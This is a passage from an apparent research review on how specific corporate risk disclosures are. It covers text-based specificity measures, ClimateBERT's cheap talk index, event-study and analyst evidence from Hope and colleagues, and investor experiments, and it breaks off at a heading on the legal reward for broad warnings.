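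The average overall rating of the seven models had a correlation of 0.55 with the NER score, close to the 0.51 for the students. Agreement was only moderate in both groups, even though their instructions pointed them towards the names and numbers that the score counts.

### A classifier that learns from labelled paragraphs

Another approach is to train a model to distinguish specific from vague text using examples of each, as researchers have done for what companies write about climate change. *ClimateBert* (2021) introduced ClimateBERT, a language model trained on over 2 million paragraphs about climate from news, research abstracts and company reports. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used versions of this model to classify paragraphs, including one that labels them specific or non-specific.

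The label depends on content. According to *Climate-Eval* (2025), a collection of tests for climate-related language software, a paragraph is specific if it contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". The sentence "We will replace the coal boilers at our largest plant with electric ones before we build any new plant" should count as specific because it gives details of an action, even though it has no entity. A sentence that only expresses support for the United Nations and its climate goals has an entity but should count as non-specific. In principle, the classifier can therefore avoid both of the errors that an entity count would make here.

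In practice, the classifier will make errors of its own. *ClimateBert* found that extra training on climate text made the underlying model better at classifying text, analysing companies' statements about risks and opportunities, and checking climate claims. Those gains suggest that the model handles climate text well, but they don't measure how often the classifier's specificity labels match a human's.

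Bingler and colleagues used the labels to build an index of cheap talk, meaning commitments that cost a company little to make:

$$\text{Cheap talk index} = \frac{\text{non-specific climate commitments}}{\text{all climate commitments}}$$

If 12 of a report's 20 paragraphs with climate commitments are non-specific, the index is 0.6. Paragraphs that make no commitment do not affect it. This is an advantage over a density score for a whole document, because a company cannot improve its index by adding names and dates to the rest of the report.

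Bingler and colleagues calculated the cheap talk index for 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, by companies in the MSCI World index of large listed firms. Their main finding is that investor pressure was associated with less cheap talk, and voluntary disclosure with more. Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a campaign by large investors to make companies act on climate change, had a cheap talk index about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar companies. The index was about 0.04 higher for companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary climate reporting guidelines, although the researchers had expected it to be lower. Setting an independently verified emissions target made no clear difference.

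If the classifier works, companies with more cheap talk should do less about their emissions. The evidence is mixed. Total emissions grew faster at companies with a higher cheap talk index from 2017 to 2020, but there was no significant relation over the full period from 2010. Companies with more cheap talk also had more negative news about their environmental record the following year, and this relation was also stronger in the later period.

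The classifier is narrower than an entity count. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which applied it to US companies, notes that it was trained on single paragraphs and cannot process a whole report. A researcher must split the report, classify each paragraph and decide how to combine the labels. Each label is either yes or no, so a paragraph with one modest detail counts the same as one with a full schedule of targets. The training paragraphs were all about climate, so using the method on pension risks or customer losses would require a new set of labelled paragraphs.

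## Do investors and analysts respond more strongly to specific disclosures?

Hope and colleagues found that, in filings from 2006 to 2011, share prices moved slightly more around the release of a 10-K when its risk factors were more specific. They also found that analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley better assessed how uncertain a share's future price was when the company's risk factors were specific. The price effect has another possible explanation. After an eventful year, a company has more amounts and dates to report, and its 10-K is also more likely to contain news that moves the share price.

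### Why precise information about risk should move prices

The prediction comes from a mathematical model by the accounting researchers Heinle and Smith. In their model, investors are unsure both how much cash a company will bring in on average and how large the variance is, meaning how far the cash flows could stray from that average. In earlier models, investors knew how risky the company was and were unsure only about the average. Investors dislike the extra uncertainty, so they pay less for the shares. A risk disclosure gives them an imperfect signal of the variance, and they give more weight to a more precise signal.

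In the simplest textbook case, investors average their old estimate with the signal:

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-w)\times\text{old estimate} + w\times\text{signal}, \qquad w=\frac{U}{U+N}$$

Here *U* is how uncertain investors were before the disclosure and *N* is how noisy the signal is. Suppose investors estimate the variance at 10 and a disclosure suggests it is 20. If the disclosure is so vague that *N* is three times *U*, the weight *w* is 0.25 and the new estimate is 12.5. If it is precise enough that *N* is a third of *U*, the weight is 0.75 and the new estimate is 17.5. Eagle's sentence about its pension fund would have a weight close to zero.

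Hope and colleagues predicted that the share price would move further when the risk factors were more specific. They didn't predict the direction because, in the model, a precise disclosure removes some uncertainty, which should raise the price, but may also reveal that the company is riskier than investors thought, which should lower it.

Hope and colleagues had to assume that a text with more names and numbers is a more precise signal of risk. This assumption isn't part of the model, and it isn't always true. The year-end dates in the Williams Controls filing, for example, don't show how variable the company's cash flows are. Hope and colleagues also give a more practical reason to expect a stronger reaction to specific disclosures. Vague information is harder for investors to extract and verify, so prices reflect less of it.

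### How the event study works

An event study measures how far share prices move in the few days around an event, after subtracting the movement that would probably have happened anyway. Here the event is the release of the 10-K, and the window runs from one trading day before it to one trading day after.

To estimate the return a share would have had anyway, Hope and colleagues used the Fama-French three-factor model, a standard tool in finance. It predicts a share's return from the return on the whole market and two gaps in returns, one between small and large companies and the other between companies whose shares are cheap and expensive relative to their accounting value. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this prediction. If the model predicts a rise of 1 percent and the share rises 4 percent, the abnormal return is 3 percent. If the share falls 2 percent instead, the abnormal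 return is −3 percent. The study ignores direction, so both count as an absolute abnormal return of 3 percent.

A short window leaves little time for unrelated news to interfere. But investors receive the whole 10-K at once, and risk factors make up only about a sixth of it, so the price may be reacting to something in the other five-sixths. Hope and colleagues used a regression to separate the two:

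$$|\text{abnormal return}| = a + b \times \text{specificity score} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

The coefficient *b* measures how much more prices move as the score rises, among companies that are alike on the 21 controls. These include company size, debt, share price volatility in the previous year, the length and readability of the 10-K, the specificity of the rest of the report, and the size of the price move when the company announced its earnings. The regression also allows for differences between industries and between years.

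### A small effect on prices

Across the 14,865 filings, the coefficient was 0.0267, which was significant at the 5 percent level. If specificity and price moves were unrelated, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur less than one time in twenty.

The standard deviation of the score is 0.03, so a filing that is one standard deviation more specific goes with an extra price move of 0.0267 × 0.03, or about 0.08 percentage points (8 basis points). The average absolute abnormal return was 4 percent, or $2.00 on a $50 share. The extra move on that share is about four cents. Even the gap between a very vague filing, with a score of 0.02, and a very specific one, with a score of 0.09, corresponds to only 19 basis points.

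Other features of a company matter much more. By the same calculation, one standard deviation more volatility in the previous year goes with about one percentage point of extra movement, roughly twelve times as much as for specificity. The effect of specificity is closer in size to the effects of other measures of the text. Hope and colleagues report that it is larger than the effect of the Fog index and smaller than the effect of the 10-K's length.

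Trading volume also rose with specificity. Hope and colleagues compared average daily volume in the three-day window with its level between 60 and 11 trading days before the filing. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with extra trading equal to about 2 percent of the normal level, but this was significant only at the 10 percent level. The result was a little stronger, reaching the 5 percent level, when they kept the stop words in the score's denominator. Volume can reflect a reaction that prices miss. If half the investors who read a disclosure become more optimistic and half more pessimistic, they will trade with each other and the price may hardly change.

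They also split the score into its parts. Amounts of money, percentages, dates and times together had a highly significant relation with price moves. Names of people, places and organisations had a relation in the same direction, but it was not significant. Of the seven classes, money and dates mattered most.

This result fits awkwardly with the example Hope and colleagues use to explain their measure, a sentence about China and Microsoft whose only entities are names. Names may still be useful to investors, since a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. But the market evidence supports counting amounts and dates better than it supports counting names.

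### Is the company just that kind of company?

Hope and colleagues ran a placebo test to check whether companies that write specific risk factors have some lasting trait, missing from the 21 controls, that also makes their share prices jump when they file. They compared each company's score from its 2006 filing with price moves around its 10-Ks in 2001 to 2004, when annual reports did not have to contain risk factors. Investors in those years could not have reacted to a text from 2006, so any relation would point to a lasting trait. The relation was not significant.

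The table shows this result, the main result and another check that compares companies that report spending on research and development (R&D) with those that don't. Each figure is the extra price movement, in basis points, associated with a score 0.03 higher. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates.

| Sample | Filings | Extra movement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
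| All companies, 2006–2011 | 14,865 | 8 | 1 to 15 |
| Placebo, 2001–2004 | 4,158 | 3 | −8 to 15 |
| Companies without R&D | 8,820 | 11 | 0 to 23 |
| Companies with R&D | 6,045 | −1 | −15 to 12 |

The placebo result doesn't rule out a lasting trait as the cause of the whole effect. Its sample is less than a third the size of the main one, so its range is wide and easily includes the main estimate of 8. Hope and colleagues also found no significant effect in a placebo test of trading volume.

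A different test is better suited to ruling out lasting company traits. Hope and colleagues replaced every variable with its change since the previous year, which removes anything about a company that stays the same. Companies whose specificity scores rose had larger increases in price movement and trading volume, and both relations were statistically significant. The published paper mentions this test only in a footnote and doesn't report the size of the effects.

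Hope and colleagues compared companies with and without R&D spending to examine proprietary costs, the harm a company suffers when competitors learn from what it discloses. They treat R&D as a sign of high proprietary costs, because companies that invest in it have more to hide. Companies with R&D spending wrote slightly less specific risk factors (a later section discusses why companies withhold detail). Specificity was related to price moves and trading volume only among companies without R&D spending. Their explanation is that risk factors are informative only if a company has enough reason to be specific.

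The difference between the two groups was significant for trading volume but not for prices, so the price difference could be chance. Having no R&D is also a rough sign of low proprietary costs. Hope and colleagues counted missing R&D figures as zero, which probably puts most banks and insurers in the low-cost group, and financial companies were about a fifth of the whole sample. Bank share prices could have jumped for many other reasons in these years, which include the financial crisis.

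### Eventful years

Neither the placebo nor the comparison of changes can rule out that events drive both the text and the price. Suppose a manufacturer's largest customer goes bankrupt in November. The risk factors in the next 10-K will probably include the customer's name, the date of the bankruptcy and the amount the customer owes. The share price may also move sharply when the 10-K appears, because the accounts show for the first time how much damage the bankruptcy did. Specificity and price movement would then rise together even if no investor read the risk factors.

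The placebo can't detect this, because an event in 2006 has no bearing on price moves in 2002. Comparing each company with itself doesn't remove it either, because an event is a change within the company. The finding that the result comes from money and dates fits this explanation rather well. In the Williams Controls filing, all the dollar amounts and several of the dates are there because of the polluted soil in Portland. A company with nothing to clean up would have had a less specific text and, probably, a share price that moved less.

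Some of the controls deal with part of the problem. One is the number of 8-Ks (reports of important events as they happen) that the company filed in the previous year. Another is the price move at the earnings announcement, which should be large when the year's results were a surprise. But these are rough measures of how much news was left for the 10-K to reveal. Hope and colleagues also found that companies with more volatile shares, more debt and larger errors in analysts' forecasts wrote more specific risk factors, so specificity does tend to rise with uncertainty.

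Events seem to affect other features of company documents too. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* found that companies with very good or very bad news write more complex disclosures than companies with unremarkable news. Complexity would therefore be correlated with the size of price moves even if complex writing had no effect on anyone. Experiments separate the effects of wording from those of events most cleanly, because they give different readers different descriptions of the same event.

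### A bigger price move is not a benefit in itself

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, by Hope and colleagues, measures the market's response by the absolute return over three days. A larger return shows that investors changed their minds more, but not that they benefited. Every shareholder who sells at the new price sells to another investor, so the price move alone doesn't make investors as a group better off. They are better off if the new price is closer to what the company is worth, if shares become cheaper to trade, or if companies can raise money more cheaply. The absolute return measures none of these, and an overreaction that reversed a week later could produce the same three-day return as a well-informed response.

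One of the additional tests is more helpful because it takes direction into account. Campbell and colleagues had earlier linked the number of risk-related words in Item 1A to the abnormal return around the filing. Hope and colleagues found that the association between more risk words and lower returns was stronger when the text was specific, although the result was only just significant at the 5 percent level. This is what we would expect if investors give specific warnings more weight. It also shows that being specific may hurt a company. Danqi Hu, one of the three researchers, told Kellogg Insight that investors who read very specific information might conclude that a company is too risky.

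In Heinle and Smith's model, the company benefits because investors demand a lower return when they are less uncertain about its risk. It is unclear how much this applies to specific disclosures, which describe risks peculiar to one company. An investor who holds hundreds of different shares has little reason to demand extra compensation for such risks, since bad luck at one company tends to cancel out good luck at another.

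### The test with Morgan Stanley analysts

The analyst test comes closer to measuring a benefit, because it compares what analysts expected with what happened. Since 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give three values for a share a year ahead. The base case is their main estimate, the bull case assumes that things go well, and the bear case assumes that they go badly. The distance between bull and bear shows how uncertain the analyst is:

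$$\text{spread} = \frac{\text{bull} - \text{bear}}{\text{base}}$$

Suppose a share costs $50 today, and the analyst gives a base case of $60, a bull case of $80 and a bear case of $40. The spread is 40/60, or 0.67, close to the study's average of 0.63. If the share costs $45 a year later, it has lost 10 percent, but the base case implied a gain of 20 percent. The error is 30 percentage points, compared with an average of 20 in the study.

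An analyst's spreads are useful only if the analyst's errors are, on average, larger for companies given wider spreads. Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan had earlier found this pattern in Morgan Stanley's reports. Hope and colleagues asked whether it was stronger for companies with specific risk factors. Because collecting the scenarios by hand was so laborious, they used only the most specific and least specific fifths of the filings. This gave them 627 observations from 2007 to 2011, 260 for specific filers and 367 for vague ones. Each observation was based on the first such report after a company's 10-K.

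For vague filers, a spread wider by 1 went with an error larger by 0.052, which was not significantly different from zero. For specific filers, the same increase went with an error larger by 0.164, and the difference of 0.112 between the two groups was significant at the 5 percent level. A spread wider by one standard deviation (0.31) therefore went with an error about 5 percentage points larger for specific filers and less than 2 points larger for vague ones.

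So analysts judged more reliably which shares were uncertain when companies' risk factors were specific. Kellogg Insight summarises this result as greater forecast accuracy, which is a different claim. Hope and colleagues write that high specificity was associated with significantly smaller errors, but the coefficient in their table is not significant.

That coefficient also applies only to a spread of zero, which no analyst would give. Combined with the 0.112, it implies smaller errors for specific filers only when the spread is below about 0.41, and more than three-quarters of the spreads were wider. At the average spread, the errors for specific filers are about 2 points larger. In a simpler version of the regression they are 7 points smaller, but this difference is again not significant. It is unclear from the data whether specific disclosures went with better forecasts.

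Hope and colleagues also found that spreads were 0.034 narrower for companies with specific disclosures, about a twentieth of the average spread, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. They take this to mean that the analysts were less uncertain about these companies.

All the analysts worked for one bank, which makes their reports easy to compare, but analysts elsewhere may not show the same pattern. The results may also be less statistically significant than reported. The calculation rightly corrects for shocks that affected all companies in the same year, but such corrections are unreliable with only five years of data. Analysts also get information from many places besides Item 1A, and companies that give details in their risk factors may also be more forthcoming when analysts call.

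### Numbers in one section, imprecise words in another

Other research on company reports also suggests that figures matter more than wording. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, examined the section of the 10-K where managers comment on the year's results. Earlier researchers had usually deleted the numbers from this text before analysing it. From the remaining words, those researchers had found that more profitable companies wrote more readable commentary, and that readability was related to how many analysts followed the company.

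Siano and Wysocki put the numbers back into the analysis, counting mainly sums of money and percentages in reports from 1994 to 2017. Once they controlled for the share of numbers in the text, most of the relation between readability and both outcomes disappeared, so the apparent effect of clear prose was largely an effect of the numbers.

One reason is that people write differently around numbers. In 1,095 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, sentences with a number were about 9 percent longer than those without, but had about 12 percent fewer words of three or more syllables. This lowers the Fog index, which weights such words heavily. Siano and Wysocki chose articles that were not about company earnings, so that managers' motives could not explain the pattern.

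Siano and Wysocki's results support the finding that amounts of money drive the market reaction to risk factors. They also show that a measure of text can easily reflect something other than what it is meant to measure. Readability seemed to matter until researchers counted the numbers in the text, and specificity could likewise seem less important if researchers had a good measure of how eventful each company's year had been. Siano and Wysocki's results are also associations, and they don't show whether numbers lead managers to write more simply or whether the numbers and the simpler writing both reflect what managers want to disclose.

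Cookson, Moon and Noh (2020) found in *Imprecise and Informative* that vague wording can also be informative. To build a list of imprecise words, they collected 433 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged as containing "weasel words", such as "it has been said" or "many consider", and picked out the words that were unusually common in them. They then calculated the share of these words in 10-Ks from 1997 to 2015. The most common included "other", "various" and "number of".

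In the ten weeks after the filing, companies with more imprecise 10-Ks had higher abnormal returns, and the gains did not later reverse. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell their shares also narrowed, which made the shares cheaper to trade. News about these companies was more positive, and their managers and directors bought more shares. Cookson and colleagues conclude that imprecise language often describes good prospects that are still too uncertain to put into figures, such as a drug in clinical trials. The effects were stronger for companies that wrote more about R&D or about the future.

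This doesn't contradict Hope and colleagues, who measure the size of price moves over three days rather than their direction over ten weeks. Imprecise words and entities can also appear together, as "various" and "$50 million" do in "Various customers owe us $50 million." But the results do suggest that text without figures can inform investors. They may also help explain why specificity made no difference among companies with R&D. If the most important facts about such a company are not yet known precisely, its most informative sentences may be imprecise, and investors may need weeks to work out what they mean.

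### Risk factors after the financial crisis

The sample of Hope and colleagues runs from just before the financial crisis to soon after it, and later research suggests that the timing matters. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that share, option and bond prices all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008. After the crisis, from 2009 to 2014, the reactions were significantly weaker. Risk factor disclosures also became less useful for predicting bankruptcy.

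Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from newly added disclosures rather than from old text that companies copy from one year to the next. Companies were apparently adding warnings that gave investors less information than new warnings used to.

Three of the six years Hope and colleagues studied fall in the earlier period and three in the later one. They report a single estimate for all six and say only that leaving out 2006 made no difference. The relation between specificity and price moves could therefore come mostly from 2007 and 2008. Or specific disclosures may have kept their value while the rest lost theirs. Beatty and colleagues' comparison can't settle this, because they didn't separate specific risk factors from vague ones.

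However, Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, found that risk factors in filings from 2006 to 2019 were still related to investors' uncertainty. They describe their study as the first direct test of Heinle and Smith's theory. It uses the options market, where traders can buy protection against large swings in a share price. This protection usually costs more than the swings that follow would justify. The extra cost, called the variance risk premium, is higher when traders are less sure how volatile the share will be.

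Lyle and colleagues measured new information about risk by counting the risk factors each company added or removed from one year to the next, using software to match their headings. The fifth of companies with the most changes averaged about 16 a year, and the fifth with the fewest averaged less than one. The researchers then paired companies from the two groups that were similar in industry, size, debt and other respects. The premium was lower for the companies with the most changes, as the theory predicts. A change in the number of words in the risk factor section made no significant difference.

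This is better evidence of a benefit than a larger price move, because the outcome is a direct measure of uncertainty. But it supports updating the list of risks, which a company could do without naming anyone or giving any figures. An eventful year is unlikely to explain the lower premium, because events would normally make traders more uncertain.

*Attentive Options Traders* (2026) also follows changes in the text, comparing the wording of each 10-K with the previous year's. It measures how much more traders pay after the filing for options that protect against a fall in the share price. It reports an effect for annual reports and a similar but weaker one for quarterly reports.

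Researchers can also use option prices to measure directly how much an announcement changed investors' view of a company's risk. Smith and So (2022) developed such a measure in *Measuring Risk Information* and found that, for earnings announcements, it predicted later volatility and the cost of capital. They report in an earlier version of the paper that it outperformed text-based measures. It would be a better benchmark for the specificity score than the size of a price move, because it separates what investors learned about risk from what they learned about profits.

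None of these studies repeats Hope and colleagues' test on later risk-factor disclosures. Boustanifar and Mansouri come closest, with a test of share returns around earnings calls, but their result depended on which language model they used for the counting.

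## What do experiments show about how readers use specific detail?

In a disclosure experiment, a researcher writes a vague and a specific description of the same risk and randomly assigns each reader one of them. Everyone reads about the same company with the same accounts, so an eventful year can't explain a difference in their answers. Experiments can also show whether detail attracts investors or puts them off, whereas the main market test measured only how far prices moved. Investors' reaction seems to depend largely on what the detail is about.

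### Naming the competitors

Arikan's *The Effect of the Specificity of the Risk Disclosure Language* examines how readers judge a company before and after a disclosed risk comes true. The final version of the experiment, from 2021, had 170 paid participants from the research website Prolific. They read about an invented online travel agency, HiddenEscapes, and then read either a specific or a vague version of its warning about competition. The specific version named two rival agencies and mentioned elderly customers and a rival's television advertising. The vague version referred only to other agencies, certain customers and attempts to improve brand recognition.

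Some participants had first read a short magazine article about fierce competition among online travel agencies. In this group, the specific warning made people less likely to invest, and the difference was significant at the 1 percent level. It made no clear difference to people who hadn't read the article. Across both groups, readers of the specific warning rated the threat from competition at 8.35 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.73 for readers of the vague one.

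Taken literally, the vague warning describes the larger threat, because "other online travel agencies" includes the two named rivals and all the others. The proposed explanation is that specific wording is more vivid, and people think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. Readers of the specific warning did find HiddenEscapes's competitors easier to picture. In a 1993 study, Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

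The role of the magazine article is less certain. The analysis excluded 25 people, about a quarter of those who read the article, because they didn't mention competition when asked what it was about. People who hadn't read the article faced no such test, so the remaining article readers were probably more attentive than the others. The wording may have affected them because they were paying attention rather than because they already knew about the risk.

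Participants then read that HiddenEscapes had lost market share and that its revenues and share price had fallen. Readers of the vague warning were more surprised than readers of the specific one (4.24 compared with 3.15), and their rating of the managers' credibility fell further (0.78 points compared with 0.26). The two groups ended up about equally willing to invest. The specific warning made some investors less willing to invest at first, but it partly protected the managers' reputation after the bad news.

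Readers might also treat detail as a hint that managers consider a risk serious. Arikan reported some evidence of this in an earlier version of the study but found none in the final version. However, participants in the final version were asked about this only after the bad news, and many answered by repeating what they had just read.

The specific warning would get a low specificity score. By a hand count, it has two entities (the names of the rival agencies) in 106 words, or 0.019 per word with stop words included. The measure wouldn't count the mentions of elderly customers and television advertising, although they may have helped readers picture the threat.

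### Causes and consequences

Yoo and Tan (2025), in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, varied two things at once in a series of controlled experiments. The risk factor dealt mainly with either the causes of a harmful event or its consequences, and the wording was either vague or specific. They define specificity as references to names of objects and to quantities, which is close to what the specificity score counts. These invented sentences illustrate the four combinations:

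| Focus | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A supplier could fail to deliver an important part | Bosch could fail to deliver fuel pumps from its plant in Mexico |
| Consequence | We could lose sales and a major customer | We could lose $30 million in sales and our contract with Ford |

Specific wording made people more willing to invest when the text focused on causes and less willing when it focused on consequences. A specificity score can't distinguish the two cases. The two specific sentences in the table each have two entities in 12 words and score 0.17, but Yoo and Tan's results suggest they would have opposite effects on willingness to invest.

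Yoo and Tan attribute the difference to knowable uncertainty, the feeling that someone could find out the answer with enough information. The idea comes from Fox and Ülkümen, who distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that could be known, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. For example, someone may understand perfectly how a die works and still be unable to predict the next throw. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a paper on how well users feel they can predict a system's behaviour, summarises Fox and Ülkümen's work.

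According to Yoo and Tan, detail about causes strengthened the feeling that a risk was knowable, and detail about consequences weakened it. Naming a supplier and a plant makes the risk seem knowable because it gives an investor something to look into. A precise loss figure doesn't explain how the loss would happen, so the event presumably seems more random.

It isn't obvious that investors should prefer knowable uncertainty. Yoo and Tan cite a working paper by Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, *Ambiguity aversion is aversion to epistemic uncertainty*. On this view, people dislike betting at unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) because they lack information that they could in principle have. Perhaps detail about a cause helps by supplying some of that information. If so, a specific cause that readers can't evaluate, such as a fault in an unfamiliar chemical process, might not reassure them.

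The published abstract gives only this mechanism. Yoo's 2018 thesis, an earlier version with the same title, found the same pattern in a single experiment but also reported a second mechanism. Readers thought managers were more credible when they were specific about causes and less credible when they were specific about consequences. Other experiments give this second mechanism little support. In the travel experiment, the wording did not affect the managers' credibility until the bad news arrived.

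### Plans for dealing with a risk

*Fruitless effort?* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detail in companies' plans for dealing with their risks affects investors. China's securities regulator requires companies to disclose these plans with their risk factors, while the SEC has worried that the plans make the risks look less serious.

In the first experiment, 96 MBA students at a Chinese university read about an invented food company with a food-safety risk and a competition risk. Everyone read the same description of the risks, but a third of the students saw no plan for dealing with them, a third saw a generic plan and a third saw a specific one. Students given the generic plan read, for example, that the company was improving its food-safety testing. Those given the specific plan also read that it had set up a testing centre and had inspected over 1,400 batches of products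 in 2021, all of which passed.

The specific plan was much longer than the generic one, so its length could have impressed the students. In the second experiment, with 43 other students, Miao and colleagues made the plans about equally long and showed the generic one either as a numbered list or as a block of text. The table gives the average of two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how attractive the investment was and one for how willing the student was to invest.

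| Plan | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.06 | not tested |
| Generic | 5.31 | 5.10 (list), 5.00 (block) |
| Specific | 6.27 | 7.29 |

A common way to express the size of such a difference is

$$d = \frac{\text{average with specific text} - \text{average with generic text}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings within groups}}$$

By this measure, the specific plan's advantage was about 0.5 over the generic plan in the first experiment and 1.1 over the list version in the second. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and anything above 0.8 a large one. Neither estimate is precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from almost exactly 0 to 1.9 points in the first experiment and from 0.7 to 3.6 points in the second, which had only 14 or 15 students in each group.

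The generic plan had no clear effect compared with no plan, and some students apparently didn't notice it. Miao and colleagues asked students whether the material had included a plan. In the first experiment, 28 of the 33 students with the specific plan answered correctly, compared with 23 of the 32 with the generic one. In the second experiment, only 7 of the 14 students who saw the generic block of text answered correctly.

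But while Miao and colleagues held the risk fixed, the two plans gave different facts about the company's response. A 100 percent pass rate is a sound reason to think better of the company. The specific plan in the second experiment also mentioned an investment of up to $10 million in testing and up to 1 million new customers. The results show that students valued favourable details, but not that they would have valued equally specific details that were less favourable, such as a pass rate of 82 percent.

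Miao and colleagues explain the effect through scenario thinking. They argue that details help readers imagine the company carrying out its plan, which makes the plan seem more likely to work and the shares more attractive. The students' ratings broadly fit this explanation, although in each experiment one link in the chain was significant only at the 10 percent level. The ratings are also only correlated with each other, and students judged the investment before giving the other ratings, so someone who already liked the company might have rated its plan highly for that reason.

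The risk ratings also fit the explanation poorly. If students liked the investment because they expected the plan to limit the risks, they should also have thought the company less risky. But the average risk rating was 5.39 with the specific plan and 5.53 with the generic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who saw the specific plan also didn't rate the managers as more competent or trustworthy. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it remains unclear why the specific plan appealed to students.

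### Why detail reassures some readers and alarms others

Together, the experiments suggest that readers respond to what a detail describes as well as to how precise it is.

| What the detail describes | Willingness to invest |
|---|---|
| The causes of a risk | Higher |
| The consequences of a risk | Lower |
| Rivals that threaten the company | Lower among people who had read about competition, otherwise unchanged |
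| What the company is doing about its risks | Higher |

A simple explanation is that specific detail helps readers imagine what is described, so a loss or a rival seems more threatening and a safety programme seems more likely to work.

The results in the first and third rows are hard to reconcile, though. Rivals are a cause of competition risk, so if Yoo and Tan are right, naming them should have made readers more willing to invest. Both versions of the travel warning ended with the statement that competition would probably hurt the company's revenues, so the names may have drawn attention to a likely loss more than to something an investor could investigate. Alternatively, vividness and knowable uncertainty may both affect readers, but in opposite directions. No single experiment appears to have tested the two explanations against each other.

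Elliott, Rennekamp and White (2015), in *Does concrete language in disclosures increase willingness to invest?*, found in two experiments that investors were significantly more willing to invest when a prospectus highlighted concrete language. Concrete language overlaps with specific language, but a phrase such as "a cracked pipe" is concrete without containing a name or amount.

Construal-level theory may explain why concrete wording appeals to people. According to the theory, people think concretely about things that seem close and abstractly about things that seem distant. Something can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, socially remote, or unlikely to happen. Concrete wording might therefore make a company feel closer and more familiar.

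The evidence for the theory has weakened. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, a replication by many laboratories, tested all four kinds of distance. On the same scale as *d* above, the effect on abstract thinking was 0.08 for distance in time, compared with 0.92 in earlier research, and 0.04 for distance in space, compared with 0.55. Likelihood had almost no effect. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared after the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. These tests changed the distance and measured abstraction, whereas the argument about disclosures is that wording affects how close readers feel. The results therefore weaken the support for that argument but don't refute it.

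### Short texts and no money at stake

None of the participants in the travel and food experiments could gain or lose money on the shares. The MBA students received course credit, and the Prolific participants received a fee for their time. Most of the students had bought shares before, but they had no way to look up the named rivals or ask how the food company chose which batches to test, as professional investors might.

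The texts were also far shorter than a real Item 1A. The travel warning was about a hundred words long and was the only risk factor that participants read. An effect found when people read one paragraph may shrink or disappear when they read a full filing.

The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* summarises a more realistic experiment, in which 100 retail investors used a modified 10-K. The experiment tested the two-page summary that the SEC now requires from companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors, and the summary didn't change the investors' judgments. The experiment tested format rather than specificity, but it suggests that presenting risk information better doesn't automatically affect people who have a whole report to read.

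### Specific but irrelevant detail

Uninformative details, such as the year-end dates in the Williams Controls filing, also raise a specificity score. If readers respond to the mere appearance of detail, such padding would impress them too. None of the three main studies compares relevant details with irrelevant ones. The details added in those studies concerned a rival, a cause, a consequence or a safeguard, all of which an investor might reasonably care about.

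Miao and colleagues argue that numbers affect investors only when they are relevant to the accompanying text, but they didn't test this. A test would need another group of students to read a plan that gave the testing centre's street address, its opening date and the name of the firm that built it. If these students liked the company as much as those who read about the 100 percent pass rate, the appearance of detail would be enough to produce the effect.

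Older research in psychology suggests that irrelevant detail might instead make readers less responsive. Zukier described a dilution effect in 1982, in which useless information weakens the influence of the useful information that comes with it. Padding would then help a company that wanted investors to overlook a serious risk, even if it didn't make the company look any better.

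## Why do companies stay vague, even when rules ask for detail?

Williams Controls told its shareholders which five manufacturers bought the most parts from it and what share of sales each accounted for. A rival parts maker could learn from this which customers to approach. Researchers call this kind of harm a proprietary cost, and it is the reason they most often give for poor disclosure. Fear of lawsuits is another reason. A rule that makes every company write about risk can also produce vague text, even from companies with nothing to hide.

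### What competitors could learn

Hope and colleagues used R&D spending as a proxy for proprietary costs and found that companies with higher R&D spending had slightly less specific risk factors. With R&D spending measured as a share of assets and specificity in percent, the coefficient was −1.201, significant at the 1 percent level.

A company that spent an extra 9 percent of its assets on R&D (one standard deviation) therefore had a score about 0.11 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 5.4 percent. In an Item 1A of 5,000 words, that is about five fewer specific words than the average of 270. About a tenth of the companies spent 13 percent of their assets or more on R&D. A company that spent 13 percent would have only about eight fewer specific words than one that spent nothing.

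The effect is in the expected direction, but it is far too small to explain why risk factors in general are vague. Company size mattered more, with a score 0.17 points lower for each standard deviation. Hope and colleagues also tried adding two more characteristics, how far a few companies dominate each industry and how much of the company's stock institutions own. The regression explained no more of the variation than before, although a company's competitors should matter a good deal if competition is the main reason for vagueness. The industry group that includes drug makers, which depend heavily on research, had an average score of 5.99 percent, above the average for the sample. (This doesn't contradict the main result, which compares companies within the same industry.)

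R&D may also lower the score for reasons other than secrecy. Dyer and colleagues sorted the text of 10-Ks by subject and found that passages on research and intellectual property were the least specific of their 13 broad categories, with a median of 35 entities per 1,000 words, compared with 51 for whole reports. They suggest that companies are protecting their secrets, but the work of Cookson and colleagues implies that unfinished research may offer few amounts and dates to report.

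### A legal reward for broad warnings

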